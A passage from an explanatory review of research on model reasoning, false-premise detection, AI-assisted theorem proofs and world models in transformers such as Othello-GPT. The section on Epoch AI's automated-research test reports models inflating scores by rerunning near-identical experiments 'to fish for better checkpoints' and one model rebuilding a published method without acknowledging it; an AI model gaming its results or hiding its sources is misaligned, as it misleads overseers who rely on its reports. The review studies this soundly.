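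When the inputs led to different answers, the models also didn't reliably follow the modality they handled best. Baichuan followed the diagram 49% of the time and the text 34%, although it was far more accurate with text. Wang, Hou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's early layers. Spreading attention more evenly in Qwen's first four layers improved its accuracy, while the same change in later layers had little effect. *C³PO* (2026) found that correct answers tended to occur when attention was spread more widely between modalities, though in the middle layers. That result is only a correlation, whereas the Qwen experiment changed the attention and measured the effect.

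### Detecting a false premise without reporting it

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 500 movie clips of one to five minutes to test whether models notice when a question misdescribes a film. One question asks the colour of a woman's dress at the moment when a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. The misleading version calls the polo shirt blue. Every question included the options "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" and "The audio detail in the question is incorrect".

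Seven of the eight open models usually accepted the false premise, rejecting at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio details. OmniVinci, for example, answered 75.4% of the ordinary visual questions correctly but caught only 6.6% of the false visual details. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94.0% of the false visual details and 48.6% of the false audio details, but it also rejected many accurate questions and answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly.

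The models might have missed the mismatch, or they might have detected it without using it. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell misleading questions from ordinary ones using the open models' internal states. For visual details, the classifiers were right 76.5% to 86.0% of the time, excluding one model with unusual results. Some misleading questions could be recognized from their wording, and a classifier given only the text was right 73.4% of the time. After the researchers removed the information they could predict from the text, accuracy was still 76.7% to 80.7%.

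This is moderate evidence that the networks detected a conflict between the question and the picture. The evidence for sound is much weaker. After the same correction, the classifiers scored 65.0% to 69.5%, less than the 71.4% for text alone. These tests also had two ordinary questions for every misleading one, so if the figures are plain accuracies, always guessing "ordinary" would have scored 67%.

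The conflict still slightly affected the models' output. Among the seven models that rarely rejected a premise, the correct rejection was the second most likely answer for 23.0% of the misleading questions, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem, even when the new prompt warned that the premise might be false or asked directly whether it was accurate.

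Nguyen and colleagues then used a classifier's output to make the rejection options more likely when the models' internal states indicated a mismatch. Averaged over the eight models, the rejection rate for false details rose from about 11% to 54%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 65% to 52%. The internal states therefore contained information that could improve the models' answers. Some of that information may have come from the wording, because the researchers do not describe removing the text clues for this experiment.

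These results are hard to explain with a simple correlational account, in which the wording of the question triggers a familiar answer and nothing in the network compares the question with the film. The network's internal states seem to depend on whether the question matches the film, at least for visual details. A critic can reply that a mismatch is itself statistically unusual, because questions in the training data usually fit their videos. The network might register that the combination is unusual without identifying the shirt as the problem, and the classifier results cannot rule this out. But a critic who says this accepts that the network relates the words to the picture, and so gives up the simplest version of the mechanism claim.

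The results are also hard to reconcile with a simple account of understanding. We expect someone who understands a question and notices a mistake in it to point the mistake out, especially when given that option, but the models usually didn't. People sometimes fail in a similar way. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. A model that accepts a false premise may therefore still have the relevant information, though finding that information inside its network doesn't prove that the model can use it to answer.

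## Can a model trained on existing text reason its way to new results?

Critics think language models that seem to reason are following the steps of similar solutions in their training data. If they are right, a model should do badly when someone alters a familiar problem without changing the method needed to solve it, and it should not be able to solve a problem that nobody has solved. In 2024 and 2025, researchers found that models made strange errors on altered problems. But by late 2026, models had helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

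### School arithmetic with new numbers

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. It is so widely used that its questions may have leaked into models' training data. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 of the problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, usually with eight worked examples in the prompt.

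Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, possibly because the original problems had leaked into their training data. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it worrying that scores varied so much between the 50 sets of questions. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and they would not expect this of a student who understood the maths. But luck alone could produce a gap like that. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the standard deviation of its score is

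$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 points, and the best of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points above the worst. The expected gap is smaller if the model finds some templates consistently easy and others consistently hard, but 12 points is still weak evidence of anything unusual.

Longer problems were harder for every model. In one template, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs \$31. The longest version adds a cheaper rate of \$0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over \$10, so the same call costs \$18. Each added clause lowered accuracy by more than the one before. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of pattern matching, but they acknowledge that a clause can add more than one step of reasoning.

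Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and the reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by over 65%, and o1-preview, then one of the best models available, also did significantly worse. Some models did not improve even when the prompt included eight correct solutions to the same problem with different numbers and no irrelevant clause.

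This is good evidence that those models relied partly on a shortcut. In school exercises, nearly every number matters, and a phrase like "five of them were smaller" often calls for subtraction. The models' procedure worked on the ordinary problem but failed on a slightly different one, much as the models that could define a rhyme scheme could not complete one. Children may also assume that every number in an exercise matters, so it would be useful to know how often they subtract the small kiwis.

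### Puzzles that get longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. The other puzzles involved swapping the positions of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

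Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Every model's accuracy fell to zero on the largest. As the puzzles approached the size where this happened, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm for the puzzle did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

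*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. If each move takes ten tokens to write, 64,000 tokens are enough for 6,400 moves, which covers a tower of 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not one of 13 (8,191 moves). The comment also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river puzzle, a boat for three can get five pairs across but not six, so a model scores zero on versions with six or more pairs however well it reasons.

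A third objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but each is easy to work out. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will fail most long puzzles, because a single illegal move spoils the solution. If errors are independent, it solves seven disks 88% of the time ($0.999^{127}$), ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. The share of puzzles solved can therefore collapse even though the model's method and reliability per move stay the same.

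These objections do not invalidate the whole study. Swapping $n$ red checkers with $n$ blue ones takes only $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, so at ten tokens a move the token limit would not matter until there were 80 of each colour. The results are still evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry out long exact procedures reliably in one attempt. A conventional program a few lines long can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. The comment recommends accepting other forms of solution. A program would be an obvious one, but many textbooks include programs for this puzzle, so a model could write one from memory.

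Both Apple studies tested models that are old by late 2026. The newer results in mathematics require far longer chains of exact steps, but the models that produced them had help that the puzzle tests did not allow.

### Training on checked answers

Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Developers collect problems such as equations with known solutions or programming tasks with automatic tests. In a common version of the method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training compares them with their group's average, as it did with Emu3.5's images. Here the reward $r$ is simply 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and solution $i$ gets the weight

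$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j.$$

If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so $A$ is 0.75 for the right ones and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution in proportion to $A$, and the model then writes new solutions. The program never checks the reasoning, so a bad argument that reaches the right answer gets the full reward.

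If all eight solutions are wrong, $A$ is zero for each and the model learns nothing from the problem. It can learn only from problems it already solves some of the time. This raises the question of whether the training creates new ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds to a language model's reasoning ability. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when each had many.

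A made-up example shows how this can happen. A base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each, average accuracy has risen from 6% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a probability of

$$1-0.98^{100}=0.87$$

of solving B, so it averages 93%, while the trained model is stuck at 50%. Training has made the model far more useful and has also narrowed what it can do.

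Letting a model attempt a problem many times also gives it more chances to guess the answer. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this problem by examining the solutions themselves. They found that the base models could already generate the trained models' reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new reasoning patterns.

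Later results are mixed. Shojaee and colleagues found that models with and without reasoning did about equally well on the established MATH-500 benchmark when given the same number of tokens, but the reasoning models did better on the newer AIME problems and on puzzles of medium length. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the models without reasoning had also gone through post-training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if it follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones.

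A curriculum might work by making the model more reliable at each step of a problem. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts ($0.3^{10}$), too rarely to be useful for training. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 35% of the time. Almost any text has some probability under a language model, including this solution and proofs that nobody has found yet, so being restricted to what the base model could already produce is not much of a limit.

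### Theorems without a known proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that encodes where the prime numbers lie. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\operatorname{li}(x)$ is a standard smooth estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that for some constant $C$ and all $x\ge2$,

$$|\pi(x)-\operatorname{li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x.$$

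Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The communities confirmed that the theorem in the files was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, as experts had already stated it in Lean's shared library, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors or hidden assumptions.

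Earlier that month, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which says roughly that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on random data. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it in terms of how many times a computer has to read a long string of bits to answer a yes-or-no question about it. If a quantum computer reads the string $T$ times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most $2T$. The influence of a bit on a polynomial $f$ is the average squared change when that bit flips:

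$$\operatorname{Inf}_i(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-f(x^{(i)}))^2\right],$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. In PSI's example,

$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3,$$

flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of only 0.01. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial varies at all, some bit has an influence above a minimum that depends on the polynomial's degree and variance, but not on how many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, working out which bit matters most now, and continuing until the polynomial is nearly constant. For most strings this takes only polynomially more reads than the quantum computer needs.

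PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

The models cannot have recited these proofs, because no earlier proofs existed. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had an unfinished manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, but it takes a different approach. The proofs do reuse existing ideas. Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of a known argument by Stepanov about a related problem, and PSI credits several earlier mathematicians. Mathematicians also build on earlier ideas, so this alone does not separate the models from people, though a critic could compare it to the video models that could combine familiar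 objects in new ways but couldn't handle an unfamiliar speed.

Some other results look less like recombination. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper almost unreadable and its central construction new and bizarre, calling it "some alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*).

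OpenAI also proved that the work of multiplying two large $n$-by-$n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^{\omega}$, where $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had told him for decades, often with extreme confidence, that $\omega$ was 2. A model that repeated the most common opinion in its training text would have given the wrong answer, much as models did with the four-stripe Adidas logo. This result is very hard to reconcile with the claim that models only follow surface cues.

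### How much did people and proof checkers contribute?

Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, he says the proof chains together many copies of an operation called a theta lift, and Claude proposed making the chain's length the square root of the length of the sum they were studying. He expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians.

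Marcus is right that an exceptional mathematician guided the work, but by Alpöge's account some of the decisive ideas came from Claude. PSI reports no comparable guidance during its run. PSI did build the research system around the model, though, and Aaronson does not know how much credit each deserves.

Proof checkers also make an unreliable reasoner much more useful. In a proof of 50 steps with ten plausible options at each, blind search would face $10^{50}$ possible sequences, too many for any computer to try. A model that picks a correct option 80% of the time gets the whole proof right about once in 70,000 attempts ($0.8^{50}$), and a checker can identify that attempt. Checking each step as it is generated would make the search much shorter. The model has to be far better than chance at picking promising steps, but it doesn't have to be reliable. This is how models can prove deep theorems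 and still make the kind of error that ruins a long puzzle.

For the same reason, a correct proof is limited evidence about how the model reasons when nothing checks its work. Published proofs also leave out failed attempts. Aaronson was surprised not to find his conjecture among OpenAI's October results, because he assumed the company had tried to prove it.

A proof can also be checked without people understanding it. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long by 22 November. It still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove in readable form, although the Lean files prove everything. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians cannot yet tell whether the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

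### Research without a proof checker

Machine learning research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

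Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the baseline. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of that improvement, but it also slowed training. Compared over similar training times, it achieved 15%, and it seemed to copy methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, even though their reasoning indicated that the scores would be misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", or saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will beat the average run by about 1.5 standard deviations. Repeated attempts are harmless in Lean, because a wrong proof fails every time, but in noisy experiments they can make a useless method look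 successful.

The test does not isolate originality. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, so the models also had trouble implementing a known idea. Owen and Bye also compared the models with a single successful paper, which many human researchers would presumably fail to match with the same budget.

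Williams suggests that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's test is consistent with this, but its task also consisted largely of mathematics and code. The main difference from theorem proving was that each idea took a long time to test and the results were noisy. The models may therefore have been limited more by slow, unreliable feedback than by the subject.

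## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned how the world works?

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move around the sun in ellipses. This let him predict their positions very accurately, but it didn't explain why they move that way, and it was no help with problems other than orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from general laws of motion and gravity. His law of gravity gives the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

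$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant.

Accurate predictions on the training task are weak evidence that a model has learned a world model, an internal representation of how a domain works that it uses across different tasks. For example, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws put Mars in nearly the same place next month, so you can't tell from that prediction which of them produced it. Newton's laws, unlike Kepler's ellipses, also describe a cannonball's path and predict how Mars would move if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. Researchers therefore have to test a model on other tasks to find out whether it has a world model.

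### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted the next positions. It did this extremely well on new solar systems. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

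The researchers then examined the model's inductive bias to test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when its data allow several. For example, the network that sorted stars from moons by location had a bias towards location. Given a few examples, a model that has learned Newton's laws should generalise in terms of masses, positions and velocities.

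The method is easiest to follow in a simple game that Vafa and colleagues also used. A piece starts on the first of five squares in a row, and each sequence lists its moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on square 2, while "right, right" leaves it on square 3. The inductive bias probe tests whether a model trained on such sequences generalises according to the current square:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of move sequences with the labels of their final squares.
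2. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 datasets of 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Have all 100 copies label the same new sequences, and compare their answers.

If a copy has learned that "right" has the label 1, it should give "right, right, left" the label 1 too. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, here the square, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label from the copy trained on dataset $D$. The probe produces two scores:

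$$R=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$S=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ is high if the copies treat sequences that end on the same square alike, and $S$ is high if they distinguish different squares. A model that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on $R$ but fail on $S$. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 0 means no useful bias and 1 is perfect. The transformer's predicted moves in this game were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 on $R$ and 0.68 on $S$. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 on $R$ and 0.92 on $S$.

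For the planets, the researchers replaced the random labels with simple functions of the Newtonian state. The fine-tuned copies often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

### A different law of gravity for every sample

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force directly. They first gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then used thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different law in each of five samples. One was

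$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

in which the force does not depend on distance at all.

These formulas are probably not rules inside the network. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when the numbers follow no simple law, so the strange results mainly indicate that the predictions followed none. The comparison method received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from those estimates all five times. Even a method that only looks up similar cases can produce the right law if it measures similarity by the right quantities, and the transformer had not learned to compare cases that way.

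The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which had to work out the scale of the force from two example values for each system, while the comparison method received the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass barely affects the planet's orbit, so almost nothing about it can be inferred from the positions. This disadvantage cannot explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the researchers had scaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which should be possible to infer from the bodies' motion. The resulting law, $F\propto m_1/e^r$, was still wrong, although the force did weaken with distance.

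Newton's law appears many times in the training data of large language models, but this did not help much in a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, with nothing to indicate that the ten numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other times were poor. The models are old now, and the difficulty of writing out hundreds of numbers may have contributed to the errors. Still, the result resembles the failures in which models defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it.

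### Good directions from an incoherent map

The earlier paper *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in transformers trained on routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The models never received a map. One learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after distances were randomly altered to imitate changes in traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

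The models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear classifier could identify the current intersection from the models' internal states at least 91% of the time.

However, checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a poor test of what it has learned. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four game with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in over 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full. The researchers therefore compared longer sequences of moves. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow exactly the same directions afterwards. They also tested the models with detours,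 sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely, but always leaving a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Location readable from internal state (%) | Same place, same continuations (%) | Valid routes, no detours (%) | Valid routes, 1% detours (%) | Valid routes, 10% detours (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 99 | 66 | 6 |
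| Shortest, altered distances | 92 | 5 | 96 | 64 | 4 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The drop from 99% to 66% means that the model must have failed on most of the routes that had a detour. The shortest routes average nearly 40 directions, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each one, about 68% of routes ($0.99^{38}$) have no detour.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

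Yet the random-walk model handled detours very well. Even with a 50% chance of a detour at each turn, 93% of its routes were valid. Its 50% score for continuations also comes from a strict test, in which a single discrepancy makes a pair of routes fail. All three models learned by next-token prediction, so the objective alone cannot explain why the other two were so fragile. The random-walk model's training data was more varied, because random walks cover side streets and roundabout routes that shortest paths leave out. But it also had about 40 times as much data as the shortest-path model and more parameters, so variety may not be the only reason it did better.

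### What it takes to get from Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer's design prevented it from learning Newton's laws, and that three changes are enough to correct this.

The first concerns how the model receives positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Every token starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token's vector explained 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances accurately, so it cannot apply an inverse-square law.

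In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, the unexplained share depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network plain coordinates.

With plain coordinates, small errors built up as the model made new predictions from its earlier ones, and the predicted planets soon fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data tested.

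The third change was to limit the model to the last two positions instead of the last 100. Newton's laws need no more than this. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_i}{\lVert\vec r_i\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion, and the third adds the sun's pull.

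In the network given two positions, a linear probe could recover the gravitational force from the internal states almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.999$) and the dimensions of the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). In the network given 100 positions, $R^2$ fell to about 0.9 for the force and rose to 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse. This second network had learned something like Kepler's method. It also made better predictions, because noise in one position matters less when a curve is fitted to many, so developers choosing the most accurate model would have chosen this one.

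A model can learn Newtonian quantities by prediction, but this training does not favour them when another description predicts better. Every orbit in this dataset was an ellipse, so Kepler's description was correct and sufficient. The video models that failed on balls at unfamiliar speeds were also trained on only a limited range of motion.

The result is less encouraging for scientists who want a model to discover an unknown law. Liu and colleagues could choose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Their task was also simpler than the original one because the sun's mass was the same in every system. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to infer a mass. Finally, they read the force from inside the network, which is a weaker test than having the network apply Newton's law to a new problem.

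### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for a world model inside a network comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with no description of the colours, rules or board.

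Othello-GPT's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The model had not simply memorised games, because its error rate rose to just 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the board from the network's internal states. The best probe misidentified the contents of a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. It had to be nonlinear, since linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains that the linear probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or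 to the opponent. A linear probe that uses those categories works well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe works even on a network with a single layer.

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They changed the internal state $x$ in small steps until the probe reported a board $B'$ that differed from the real one by one square:

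$$x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $L$ is its mismatch with $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. The researchers made the edit in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board.

If the network uses this board to predict moves, it should predict moves that are legal on $B'$, even though its input, the list of moves, has not changed. The edit had this effect, reducing the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12 when the predictions were judged against $B'$. On boards that could never arise in a legal game, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned which moves to predict in those positions from its training games.

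Othello-GPT learned only from sequences of symbols and still represented the board. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* infers that a model trained only on form has no model of the world, and this result shows that the inference does not hold in general. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar representations in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. But Othello has a small board and exact rules, and 20 million random games cover it far more thoroughly than any text covers the world.

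The training games mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on about 112,000 tournament games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* reports that this network usually treated the same board differently when different openings had led to it, and that it failed immediately when forced to play unexpected moves. The network trained on random games continued almost perfectly after such moves. Random walks also gave the best results for the taxi routes, and in both cases there were far more random examples than other ones.

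Even a model trained on millions of random Othello games may not learn a single representation of the board that it uses for every task. In the inductive bias probe, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. It was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). Because the model was trained only to predict moves, it may have learned just enough about the board to predict them. Vafa and colleagues also cite a separate analysis in which an Othello model seemed to rely on a collection of rules of thumb.

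Their own results include some evidence in the model's favour. When they trained the transformer on a new task, working out which player had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy. A transformer without pretraining reached only 75.4%, although it had scored at least as well as the pretrained one on both parts of the probe. The pretrained model had clearly learned something useful about the board from predicting moves. Random labels may therefore be too harsh a test, because a model that is good at learning sensible facts about a board can still be bad at learning arbitrary ones.

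### Decodable information and used information

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from a network's internal states, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network stores a car's colour in one number, and every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe could read the colour perfectly, but the colour could never affect the output. The taxi models are a real example. A probe could usually find the current intersection, but the models failed to continue consistently from it.

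A probe can also succeed by computing part of the answer itself. On the untrained Othello network, linear probes were wrong about 27% of the time, while always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The untrained network has learned nothing about Othello, but its internal states still depend on the moves it received, and the probe learns to predict the board from them. Researchers therefore need to compare probe results on trained and untrained networks.

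Editing the information stored inside a model is a better test of whether the model uses it. Changing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves, whereas changing the stored number in the car example would have no effect. The best edits also test an exact prediction of how the output will change. Any large disturbance may alter a network's output, but it is very unlikely to make the output match the legal moves for a specific board that legal play could never produce.

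Even so, evidence from edits can be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods, including probes and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and the standard statistics of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

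An edit also shows only that the network uses the information for the task being tested. A model may use its internal representation of the board to choose a move but not to learn a different task. A successful edit is therefore compatible with a poor score on the inductive bias probe.

The same distinction applies to some of the failures with images. A linear classifier could read the number of legs from an image encoder, so the information was available, but this doesn't show that the language model used it to answer.

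### Tracing the steps inside Claude

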